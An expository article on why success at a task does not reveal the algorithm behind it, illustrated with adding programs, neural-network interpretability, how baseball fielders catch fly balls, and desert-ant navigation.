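# Mistaking a system's competence for the algorithm an observer would use

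## What is the mistake, and why is it easy to make?

A system can succeed at a task without following the method that a person would write down for it. A baseball fielder may catch a fly ball by following a simple visual rule, without ever working out where the ball will land. Animals can likewise find their way home, and neural networks can add numbers or play board games, without using the method a person would expect. An observer who infers the method from the success can therefore credit a system with a calculation it never makes, or overlook one that it does make.

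The mistake is to infer from a system's competence at a task that it uses the idealized algorithm for that task. Competence here means reliable success, whatever produces it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that produces outputs from inputs, and the idealized algorithm is the general, correct one that an observer would write down for the task, such as column addition for sums or the equations of flight for a ball. The system may instead use a heuristic, which is a rule that takes little computation, uses part of the available information, and works in a limited range of conditions.

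### Behaviour, function and algorithm

A system's behaviour is the finite record of the inputs it has received and the outputs that followed. Its function is the mapping from every possible input to its output, including inputs nobody has tried. Its algorithm is the series of steps it takes to get from an input to an output.

The neuroscientist David Marr based his theory of vision on a separation of this kind. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a returned item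 cancels its own price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds. It might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry when a column exceeds nine. The level of implementation covers the physical parts. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Several algorithms will often do the same job, even after someone has chosen how to write the numbers. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the levels to neural networks. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match" is a claim about the algorithm, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation. A high score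 on a grammar test supports the first claim but doesn't settle the other two.

Marr's own research shows that an algorithm can suit a task without being the one the brain uses. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the left eye's image to the right eye's, a step in seeing depth. Experiments on human perception later convinced them that the brain does not use it and that a second algorithm, from 1979, is roughly right. Their account of what the brain computes did not change. Perceptual experiments can tell such algorithms apart because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need.

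The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the distinction another pair of names, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside Marr's levels. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, checks only for weak equivalence.

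### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs add whole numbers. One looks up the answer in a table that lists all 231 pairs of numbers whose sum is 20 or less. The other does column addition. A tester who tries all 231 pairs will give both programs a perfect score.

The table has no entry for 13 + 12, while column addition returns 25. That one question is enough to identify the table, but answering it correctly does not prove that a program can add. A third program might carry from the units to the tens but drop any carry out of the tens, and it would still match column addition on every sum up to 99.

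| Question | Lookup table | Column addition | Column addition with one carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 13 + 12 | no answer | 25 | 25 |
| 57 + 68 | no answer | 125 | 25 |
| Score on all pairs from 0 to 99 | 2.3% | 100% | 50.5% |

More programs of this sort are easy to invent: one drops the carry at the third column, another at the fourth, and so on without end. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) states the general result, that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given algorithm on a finite set of inputs. Nor can cleverness replace testing altogether. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) cites a theorem of 1953 by Henry Rice, from which it follows that no algorithm can take any two programs and decide whether they agree on every input. The paper therefore settles for a weaker and measurable quantity, the rate at which a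 program f disagrees with the correct function f\* on inputs x drawn from some population μ:

err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f\*(x)], with x drawn from μ.

A perfect score is evidence of a low error rate. If a tester draws n questions at random from the population, a program with error rate ε gets all of them right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 questions and an error rate of 3 per cent, that probability is just under 5 per cent. A perfect score on 100 questions makes an error rate above 3 per cent hard to believe, and a perfect score on more questions lowers that bound. It also rules out every algorithm that would have failed any of the questions. But the bound holds only for the population the questions were drawn from. The lookup table has an error rate of zero on sums up to 20 and of almost 98 per cent on pairs of numbers up to 99.

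No amount of testing for right answers can show which algorithm a program uses. Even a tester who somehow learned that a program returns the correct sum for every pair of numbers would know only which function it computes. The program might add by columns, convert both numbers to binary first, or start at the larger number and count up one step at a time.

The same problem is worse with trained neural networks, because nobody writes their algorithms. Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the examples, and there is usually more than one way to fit them. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the examples they trained on.

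### Performance and underlying capacity

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a driver called Maha. Maha is driving home from work on a route she knows by heart when her partner calls and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. She arrives home with the children, and an observer knows nothing else about the trip.

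Maha may have found the school with a map, on her phone or in her head, and that seems the obvious explanation. But she could also have tried every possible route until she reached the school, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to lead there from any starting point in the area. We can't tell which she did from the trip alone, and a failed trip would be just as ambiguous. If Maha comes home without the children, she may have no map, a map with a small error, or an excellent map but roadworks on every street.

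Psychologists and linguists describe such cases with a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between performance, which is outward behaviour, and competence, which is the knowledge or machinery inside a system that explains what it can do. A system can have competence in this sense and still fail every test. The term is confusing because in everyday use "competence" means the success itself, so "underlying capacity" is a clearer name for what Chomsky meant. Maha, with her right-turn rule, is competent at reaching the school in the everyday sense, but she lacks the underlying capacity for navigation that her success suggests.

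How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Yetman points out that a heuristic can be quite robust within its own surroundings, and that no universal threshold separates robust behaviour from the rest. The right-turn rule is enough to predict whether the children will get home on an ordinary day. But once a crucial turning closes, or Maha moves to another city, the outcome depends on whether the route comes from the rule or from a map.

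In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, with no mention of knowledge. By their account, a giant table of memorized sums lacks the capacity to add because it cannot handle new cases. A network with a general addition algorithm would have that capacity, even if no human has ever added that way.

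### Testing answers and looking inside

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and evaluators usually score it on the answers alone. Such tests are fast and cheap, and they work on models whose owners keep the internals secret. Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity, the numbers that its artificial neurons pass along as they process an input, to find out how the network arrives at its output. The main reason for doing both, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, is that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations, one robust and the other a set of brittle shortcuts.

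A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity to see what depends on it. They may overwrite a component's activity with values from a different input (patching), remove it (ablation) or push it in a chosen direction (steering). A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this work, the result depends on whether they replace the missing activity with zeros, averages or values resampled from other inputs.

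The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic test from child psychology to show how kinds of evidence differ. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while Maxi is out, and the question is where Maxi will look. A language model that answers "blue" may have tracked Maxi's belief, or the puzzle may have appeared in its training data. A probe can show whether the model's activity encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. If researchers then switch the encoded belief to green and the model answers "green", the encoded belief probably helps to produce the answer.

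The adding programs illustrate the same point about probes. The lookup program holds both numbers in memory while it searches its list, so a probe could learn to read from that memory whether the sum needs a carry, even though the program never carries. Deleting the program's entry for 7 + 8 removes only that answer, whereas disabling the carry step in column addition makes 7 + 8 come out as 5 and causes errors in every other sum that needs a carry.

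Evidence from interventions is the strongest of these kinds, and a formal test called causal abstraction builds on it, but it is scarce. Van Duijn and colleagues note that gathering it requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which has confined most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues add that an analysis may correctly identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others.

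### Why observers err

Observers tend to know one good method for a task, so they guess that a competent system uses it. When Maha copes with an unfamiliar errand, they think of a map, because it is hard to picture how a fixed rule could produce such flexible behaviour. This is a reasonable first guess, but linguistics researchers disagree about how much such guesses can support. Philip Resnik, and separately Nair and Phillips, objected that a language model's match with human behaviour is not enough by itself to draw conclusions about the algorithm people use to process sentences. The reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), defends such matches as a source of good hypotheses, since different architectures sometimes converge on similar internal representations. Both positions can be right, because a match gives a researcher a hypothesis to test, and the mistake is to accept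 that hypothesis without testing it.

Observers also test in familiar conditions, where different procedures give the same results, so the tests can't show which procedure a system uses. Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks, so an observer may conclude that it works through the tasks as people do. But Richardson and colleagues report that when experimenters removed the task instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still fit the choices people had made with the original instructions. This suggests that it was not using the meaning of the instructions.

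A compact explanation is also easier to predict from, and people prefer it even when it is wrong. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm used a single, readily available concept and applied it as they would. When any of these conditions failed, they did little better than chance, even if the algorithm only counted words, yet they still tended to explain the rankings in ways that met the conditions. The participants were predicting outputs, not describing mechanisms, so the study bears only indirectly on claims about what happens inside a system. But the same preference is easy to recognize in the adding example. "It adds" is one idea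 and predicts every answer up to 20, while a list of 231 entries is no use as an explanation.

These habits favour over-attribution, which is crediting a system with a more general procedure than the one it uses. The opposite error, under-attribution, is denying a system a general procedure or internal model that it has, usually because it fails some test. Both errors occur. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a team led by Lakretz found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the human participants or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study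 language models routinely warn against inferring capacity from success, but almost never warn against inferring incapacity from failure.

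## Do fielders compute where the ball will land?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who throws a ball high in the air and catches it behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations to predict its path, whether or not he has ever heard of such equations. This describes only what the man can do. But Dawkins added a claim about how he does it, which is that at some subconscious level "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on".

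Psychologists have tested that claim on a harder version of the task, in which the catcher has to run for a ball that someone else hits. This is called the outfielder problem, after the baseball players who stand far from the batter. The idealized algorithm is to estimate the ball's launch speed and direction, solve the equations of flight for the landing point, run there and wait. In the 1980s, Saxberg proposed that fielders do something like this with an internal simulation of the flight (described in Wilson and Golonka, 2013, *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*). The main alternative is the gaze heuristic, in which a fielder watches the ball and adjusts her running to control how it appears to move. This brings her to the landing point without her having to know where it is.

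### The view from the landing point

The physicist Seville Chapman worked out in 1968 what a fielder would see. Leave out air resistance, and let a ball fly towards the fielder for T seconds at a horizontal speed u. At time t its height above eye level is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it has a horizontal distance of u(T − t) left to cover. A fielder at the landing point looks up at the ball at an angle α. The tangent of that angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her:

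tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] ÷ [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u)

The remaining time cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. If she stands d metres too deep, the ball's distance from her is u(T − t) + d, so the remaining time no longer cancels and the rate changes during the flight. The table gives the tangent for a ball that stays up for 3 seconds at a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and lands 45 metres from the bat, with g at 9.8.

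| Where the fielder stands | tan α after 1 second | tan α after 2 seconds | How it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | Steadily |
| 10 m too deep | 0.25 | 0.39 | More and more slowly |
| 10 m too close | 0.49 | 1.96 | Faster and faster |

For the fielder who is too deep, the tangent soon starts to fall and is down to 0.35 by 2.5 seconds. After 2.3 seconds, the ball passes over the fielder who is too close. A fielder can therefore tell which way to run from whether the tangent is speeding up or slowing down, without estimating the ball's speed or distance.

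Chapman also considered a fielder who runs at the constant speed that brings her to the landing point at the same time as the ball. If she runs in at speed v, the tangent is gt/(2(u + v)), which again rises steadily. The fielder who starts 10 metres too deep would have to run at 3.3 metres per second, and she would see tangents of 0.27 and 0.53.

This result does not yet give her a method, because to pick that speed at the start she would have to know how far away the ball will land and when. McLeod and Dienes (1996) raised this objection in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*. They noticed that she doesn't need that particular speed, because any steady rise in the tangent will do. The ball's horizontal distance from her always equals its height divided by tan α. If the tangent rises steadily from a positive value, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down. By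 then the height has fallen to zero, so the distance has too, and she has reached the ball.

This argument holds even if the ball does not follow a parabola. That matters on a real field, because air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent, according to an estimate by the physicist Peter Brancazio that McLeod and Dienes cite. Researchers call the strategy optical acceleration cancellation, because the fielder runs to cancel any acceleration in the tangent. It works only if the ball is travelling towards her and she can run fast enough.

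Popular accounts often give a simpler rule. In *Gut Feelings* (2007), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer described a fielder who fixes her gaze on the ball, starts running and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. In theory, this would also bring her to the ball, but she could not run the path it requires. Suppose the fielder who is 10 metres too deep watches the ball for one second before she runs. She can then either keep the tangent of the angle rising at its current rate or keep the angle fixed. The next table shows how far behind the landing point she would have to be under each rule.

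| Time since the hit | Tangent rising steadily | Angle held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 8.8 m | 22.5 m |
| 2.0 s | 6.3 m | 25.0 m |
| 2.5 s | 3.3 m | 17.5 m |
| 3.0 s | 0 m | 0 m |

With the steady tangent, she runs forward throughout, gradually speeding up to almost 7 metres per second as she reaches the ball, whereas the constant angle requires her to retreat 15 metres in one second and then come back 25 metres in another. McLeod and Dienes likewise object, in general terms, that holding the angle constant can send a fielder the wrong way for a ball that drops in front of her and makes her overshoot one that lands behind her.

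### How skilled fielders run

To find out whether people follow the steady-tangent rule, McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers: a professional footballer, a professional-level cricketer and four keen amateur cricketers. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each man at an angle of 45 degrees. The speed varied unpredictably between about 20 and 25 metres per second, so some balls fell short and others went over his head. The researchers read the fielder's position from the film and calculated the ball's position from its launch, flight time and landing point, allowing for drag. From the two positions, they worked out the angle of his gaze at each moment.

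The fielders typically waited about half a second, accelerated until the tangent was rising steadily, then adjusted their speed to keep it that way. In a random sample of 42 successful catches, the acceleration of the tangent differed reliably from zero in only three. The deviations were also smaller than a fielder would have seen if he had run to a spot 2 metres from the right one.

Their running speeds varied much more. On long runs the fielders accelerated all the way. On medium runs they accelerated and then held their speed, and on short ones they accelerated and then slowed down. None of these patterns matches the constant speed in Chapman's analysis, but the steady-tangent rule can produce all of them.

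Two further observations counted against the idea that fielders run to a known spot. First, unless they had only a metre or two to cover, they were still moving when they made the catch, running through the landing point as the ball arrived. Second, McLeod and Dienes raised the launch angle to 64 degrees, which kept the ball in the air for about 4 seconds instead of 3 but brought it down at a similar distance. If the fielder had known the landing point, he could have used the extra second to get there early and wait, which is safer, but he ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball.

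A failed catch fits the same pattern. One fielder set off too slowly after a ball that was going over his head. The tangent kept accelerating, and he kept speeding up until the ball passed just beyond his outstretched hand. On a successful run to about the same place, the acceleration of the tangent fell to zero and the fielder stopped speeding up.

The rule also helps explain how fielders can start in the right direction so early. Balls launched at 22.3, 24.0 and 25.7 metres per second land 5 metres in front of a fielder, at his feet and 5 metres behind him, yet their paths hardly differ in the first 0.84 seconds. By then the fielders had set off in the right direction on 74 per cent of catches. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a landing point from so little information. Choosing between forward and backward takes much less, and the sign of the tangent's acceleration is almost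 always enough.

McLeod and Dienes did not test whether the fielders knew where the ball would land, and they left open the possibility that fielders know but choose not to use the knowledge. They also doubted that a fielder's brain needs to compute the acceleration of a tangent. The visual system is not very sensitive to acceleration, and a fielder could produce the same run by letting the angle rise at a rate that falls in the right proportion as the angle grows. So even if the rule describes the running correctly, more than one algorithm could produce it.

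### Balls hit to one side

The steady-tangent rule controls only forward and backward running. For balls hit to the side, a fielder also needs a second rule, such as keeping the compass direction to the ball constant. A sailor can use the same cue to tell that two ships are going to collide. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) proposed a single rule for both directions, the linear optical trajectory.

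If the fielder's view is treated as a flat picture with the batter at the bottom, the ball climbs and drifts to one side as she runs. According to this theory, she runs so that the climb and the drift stay in proportion, which keeps the ball's image moving along a straight, slanting line. If the line starts to curve, she corrects her path. The Spokesman-Review reported at the time that McBeath's team had videotaped college students chasing fly balls and found slightly curved running paths, which McBeath compared to those of hunting animals. The Los Angeles Times' *Outfielders Use Eyes, Not Head* (1995) linked the theory to outfielders repeatedly running into walls. A fielder who follows the ball's image without a landing point in mind has no warning that the ball will land beyond the fence.

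Supporters of the two rules argued for years. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) reports two objections to the straight-line rule. The first is that a straight line doesn't guarantee a catch, since balls that a fielder misses can trace one too. The second is that a ball hit straight at her has no sideways drift, so its image follows a straight line wherever it lands. *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2002) re-examined balls from experiments by McBeath's side and argued that the fielders had followed the optical acceleration cue.

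On the other side, *Navigational strategy used to intercept fly balls under real-world conditions* (Wang, McBeath and Sugar, 2014) describes the straight line as a more general form of the same idea, which cancels acceleration in both directions at once. Eleven volunteers caught balls in a gymnasium while a field of dots moved across the wall behind the thrower. When the dots drifted the same way as the ball, the fielders' paths curved more forward at first and then to the side. When the dots drifted the opposite way, the order reversed. So the fielders seem to judge the ball's motion partly against the background, as the straight-line rule suggests. But a fielder who predicted the landing point from the ball's apparent sideways speed might make similar errors, so the experiment doesn't settle whether fielders predict.

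Neither rule requires the fielder to compute where the ball will land, so the dispute over the two rules matters less to this question than it might seem.

### Altering the flight in mid-air

On ordinary balls, a fielder who predicts the landing point and a fielder who follows either rule will take similar paths and make the catch. To tell these strategies apart, a 2009 study by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wear virtual-reality headsets and chase simulated balls around a room 40 feet square. Some of the balls changed course in mid-flight, following a physically impossible path. A fielder who had computed the landing point from the launch would keep running to the wrong place, while one who was cancelling optical acceleration would change her run in a particular way.

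Brown University reported that the players ran forward or backward as the cancellation rule predicts. The researchers concluded that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball, and Warren said that fielders don't need "a lot of heavy computation in their heads" to find the landing point. This is stronger evidence than filmed catches, because the researchers changed what the fielders saw and their running changed in response. It is strong evidence against the idea that fielders make a single forecast at the start, but less decisive against the idea that they keep revising a forecast, because a fielder who did that would also respond when the ball changed course.

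Fielders' eye movements also suggest that they don't compute the landing point in advance. Postma, den Otter and Zaal fired tennis balls from 20 metres away at ten women wearing mobile eye trackers, and got usable data from eight of them. Some balls were within reach and others were not. The women watched the ball for 95.5 per cent of the time when they caught it, and for 92.9 per cent of the time until they gave up on it when they did not, even when they were running close to full speed. A fielder who had computed the landing point early in the flight could have looked away, but she could also have kept watching to improve her estimate, and the researchers accept that continuous tracking does not rule out prediction.

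### An agent that predicts and still fits the rule

Wilson and Golonka went further and took the shape of fielders' runs to rule out the computational strategy. A fielder who had computed the landing point should take the shortest way there, which on open ground is a straight line, but fielders don't typically run straight to it.

Their argument assumes that a fielder who predicts would trust her first prediction. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a fielder who has good reason not to. Their agent has an internal model of the ball's flight, and it keeps a running estimate of where the ball is and how fast it is moving, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Its view of the ball is noisy, and becomes noisier when the ball is away from the centre of its gaze. At every step the agent forecasts the rest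 of the flight and looks for the sequence of movements, of both body and gaze, with the lowest total cost:

cost = w₀ × (expected miss distance)² + w₁ × (uncertainty at the end) + w₂ × (uncertainty along the way) + effort

The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts. The agent carries out the first movement in the plan, observes the ball again and makes a new plan. This is a form of optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best sequence of actions over time. To keep the simulation realistic, Belousov and colleagues based the agent's running speeds on Usain Bolt's sprint data and on world records for running backwards.

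When the ball was near enough for the agent to keep it in view, the agent took a curved path, and the tangent of its gaze angle rose almost linearly with time. The compass direction to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The vertical and sideways tangents stayed in proportion, as the linear optical trajectory requires. The agent matched these heuristics about as closely as human fielders did in the original experiments, although its program contains none of them. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025), a review that shares an author with the simulation, stresses that the agent neither measures nor represents the angles in the heuristics.

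The cost formula helps to explain the match. An early forecast is unreliable, so the agent does better to keep watching the ball than to sprint to its first guess. The formula penalizes the final miss distance and hard acceleration but doesn't reward arriving early, so the agent has no reason to reach the landing point first and wait. This weakens the argument that McLeod and Dienes drew from their high, slow balls. A fielder who runs more slowly when she has more time may lack a forecast, or she may have one and be saving effort.

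So an agent that predicts the whole flight can also produce the regularity in the tangent, which looked like evidence of a simple rule. An observer who concludes from the regularity that the fielder must be using the rule has also inferred an algorithm from behaviour alone. If the fielder does predict the flight, the error is under-attribution, because the observer denies her an internal model that she has.

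The simulation does not show that people work this way. Belousov and colleagues describe their account as a computational-level explanation, in a sense that goes back to Marr. It explains why this kind of run is a good solution to the fielder's problem, but not how a brain arrives at it. The agent solves a difficult optimization problem many times during each flight, while a person might get nearly the same result by keeping a tangent steady. The claim in the paper's title would still be true if every fielder used that heuristic.

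The two accounts differ when the ball is hit so far over the fielder's head that she cannot reach it by running backwards. The simulated agent then turns away from the ball, sprints towards the landing area, and turns round to find the ball again. The gaze regularities break down while it does this, and they do not hold even in the last moments, when the agent is watching the ball again.

In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays of the New York Giants turned his back on a long hit, ran to the centre-field fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. Brancazio wrote that the best outfielders can turn away from the ball, run to the landing point, then turn back and wait. A rule that depends on watching the ball can't guide a fielder while her back is turned. According to Brown University's account of the 2009 study, Mays's catch is famous because fielders so rarely do this, and he may have been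 lucky. One catch can't settle the question, but it suggests that skilled fielders can partly rely on a forecast of where the ball will land when they have no better option.

Belousov and colleagues also varied how reliable the agent's forecasts were and how slowly it reacted. The agent relied only on prediction when its forecasts were reliable and its reactions were slow, but it kept turning back to look at the ball when its forecasts were unreliable. An outfielder has about 3 seconds and a reaction delay of about 0.2 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to watch and correct. The catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second and may have to rely on prediction. So evidence that people predict in one ball game doesn't show that they predict in another.

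### Giving up on a ball

A fielder also has to recognize when a ball is out of reach, and the steady-tangent rule gives little help with this. She can tell from the tangent's acceleration whether she needs to run faster or slower, but not by how much, because a ball 1 metre up and 1 metre away appears at the same 45-degree angle as one 10 metres up and 10 metres away. Wilson and Golonka suggested that the ball is uncatchable if she is running as fast as she can and still can't cancel the acceleration.

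Postma, Smith and colleagues tested that idea in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017). Six people with long experience of ball sports, but not of baseball, each faced 96 tennis balls. They had to catch as many as they could and call "no" as soon as they realized they couldn't reach a ball. If they relied on the rule, they should have called "no" only after reaching top speed.

They called much earlier than that. Across 218 calls, they were running at an average of 46 per cent of their maximum speed when they called, and sometimes they were standing still. They had gone above 90 per cent at any point before the call in only two cases. The average call came 1.4 seconds after launch, a little over halfway through the ball's flight.

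The fielders must have used something other than the rule to judge that the ball was out of reach, perhaps a rough sense of its range compared with how fast they could run. Postma and colleagues assumed that the calls were accurate and did not check them against what each person could have reached. Nobody called "no" and then made the catch, but a fielder who has given up is unlikely to catch the ball. The result also concerns a judgment about running, and a person might judge the ball's range one way and control her steps another. Still, it removes one reason to think that fielders have no idea where the ball is going.

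### Changing gravity

A fielder has to assume something about gravity to forecast the ball's flight, but not to cancel its optical acceleration. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) used this difference to compare the two accounts in virtual reality. They first worked out how a person who knows the ball's real size and the strength of gravity could forecast its flight from what she sees.

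If the ball has a diameter s and fills a small angle θ in her view, its distance is about s/θ. Suppose that just after launch her gaze angle is rising at a rate r. The ball must then be climbing at about r times its distance, or rs/θ. A ball that leaves at an upward speed v returns to the same height after 2v/g seconds, so

flight time = 2rs/(gθ)

Similar steps give the ball's sideways and forward speeds, and multiplying those speeds by the flight time gives the landing point. The model repeats this calculation as the fielder moves and steers her towards the latest estimate, so it keeps correcting its prediction instead of making just one before she runs.

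The model is testable because its formula includes g. If gravity in the virtual world is 10 per cent stronger than a person assumes, she will think a 3.5-second flight will last 3.85 seconds and misjudge where the ball will land. If the ball is larger than she assumes, she will underestimate its flight time.

Aguado and López-Moliner tested twelve people and analysed data from eleven. Each saw 900 simulated footballs launched from 40 metres away, which came down 3 metres from the starting position in one of ten directions. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger, and the ball was its usual size, 10 per cent smaller or 10 per cent larger. The ball disappeared after 90 per cent of its flight. Participants then headed for where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye level. They received no feedback.

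When gravity was stronger, the runners' paths bowed outward more as they ran forward to the ball. A simulated fielder using the heuristic of cancelling optical acceleration showed the opposite trend, and it still failed to match the data when the researchers gave it extra adjustable settings. The predictive model reproduced the runners' trend. It also fitted their speeds somewhat better, accounting for about 98 per cent of the variation in both sideways and forward speed, against 94 and 96 per cent for the heuristic.

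The best fit came from a blend, not Earth's gravity alone, with a weight of 19 per cent on Earth's gravity and 81 per cent on the simulation's, which participants could have picked up from the way the balls moved. With that blend, a person facing the stronger gravity would overestimate the flight time by less than 2 per cent. The button presses suggested greater reliance on Earth's gravity, with a weight nearer one half, perhaps because the ball was out of sight by then. Ball size affected when people pressed the button but had little effect on where they ran.

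These results are the best evidence so far that outfielders predict where the ball will land, but they come from a small and unusual test. A landing point 3 metres away is only a few steps away, while the longest runs in the 1996 study were about 10 metres. The simulation left out air resistance, which makes prediction harder on a real field. Because the ball vanished before it came down, participants had to guess where it would land, and without feedback they couldn't discover that a strategy was failing. The researchers also compared their model with only one version of the heuristic, and another might do better. Their model missed some of gravity's effect on sideways running.

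Aguado and López-Moliner allow that some combination of visual cues could serve the same purpose without any internal representation of gravity, and they do not claim that the brain stores a value for g and puts it into a formula. They point out that when gravity is normal, their model and the cancellation rule predict almost identical runs, so they see no conflict with the experiment by Fink, Foo and Warren, which never varied gravity.

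### What is established

There is strong evidence that fielders do not calculate where an ordinary fly ball will land once, at launch, and then run to that spot. They watch the ball almost continuously, respond when its path changes, and usually reach the landing point at the same moment as the ball. When the ball is coming towards them and they have time to keep it in view, they run so that the tangent of their gaze angle rises at a nearly constant rate. This description of their behaviour is well supported and holds for real balls slowed by the air.

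Researchers still disagree about what produces this behaviour. The fielder may be cancelling optical acceleration, or she may be making a forecast and revising it as she runs. She may also do both, cancelling optical acceleration while she can see the ball and using a forecast when she has to look away or decide whether to give up. Constantly revising a forecast would be close to what Dawkins suggested, but cancelling optical acceleration alone would not. Dawkins's own example was a man catching a ball he had thrown himself. He hardly has to run but must close his hand at the right moment, and Belousov and colleagues cite experiments in which people catching balls appear to time the ball's arrival with an internal model of gravity.

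Rothkopf and Hayhoe propose another test, in which the ball flies over the fielder's head from behind. The optimal-control model predicts that she will switch between looking where she is running and looking at the ball, but the heuristics do not predict this.

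## Do animals navigate by maps and calculations?

People who watch an ant run straight home, or a dog take the quickest route to a ball, often guess that the animal has calculated its path, as they do with fielders. Experimenters can test this guess more rigorously in animals than in baseball players, because they can change the length of an ant's legs or numb part of a rat's brain.

### How a desert ant finds its nest

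The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, which have almost no landmarks. It wanders for more than 100 metres looking for dead insects, then runs back to its nest in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, keeping a running record of its direction and distance from the start of the journey. Bees, spiders, crabs, rodents and people can do the same.

The idealized algorithm is vector addition. Suppose the ant walks a series of legs, each with a length ℓ and a compass bearing θ measured clockwise from north. Its position relative to the nest is then

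distance east = Σ ℓ sin θ, distance north = Σ ℓ cos θ

and the way home is the same vector reversed. An ant that walks 10 metres north and then 5 metres east is 11.2 metres from its nest, on a bearing of 26.6 degrees.

The ant depends heavily on this record. If experimenters carry an ant from a feeding site to the nest entrance, it doesn't go in. It ignores the smell of the nest and the nestmates rushing in and out, and runs off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024, *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*).

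In 1988 Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner studied ants' errors to find out how the ants navigate. They made ants walk out along a channel with a sharp bend, then released them on open ground and measured the direction they took. The ants made small, systematic errors, turning too far towards the side of the first leg. Müller and Wehner concluded that the ants use a simple approximation instead of true vector addition.

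The simplest version of Müller and Wehner's idea is to average the ant's bearings, weighted by the distance walked on each. For 10 metres north and 5 metres east, this gives (10 × 0 + 5 × 90)/15 = 30 degrees, which is 3.4 degrees off. But averaging fails when the ant doubles back. After 10 metres north and 5 metres south, the ant is due north of its nest, but the average bearing is 60 degrees. Müller and Wehner therefore adjusted the rule so that steps straight back towards the nest shorten the estimated distance without changing the estimated direction. The adjusted rule matched the ants' errors well.

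An ant that adds correctly can still get a consistently wrong answer if its readings are distorted. It reads its direction from the pattern of polarized light in the sky, and a channel hides most of the sky. In a later experiment with channels, Voegeli and colleagues calculated that the resulting compass errors would make two feeders 4.1 metres apart seem anywhere from 2.3 to 5.7 metres apart, depending on the time of day and on which side the second feeder lay. The ants' searches shifted accordingly. These errors reverse between morning and afternoon, so they probably don't explain the 1988 results.

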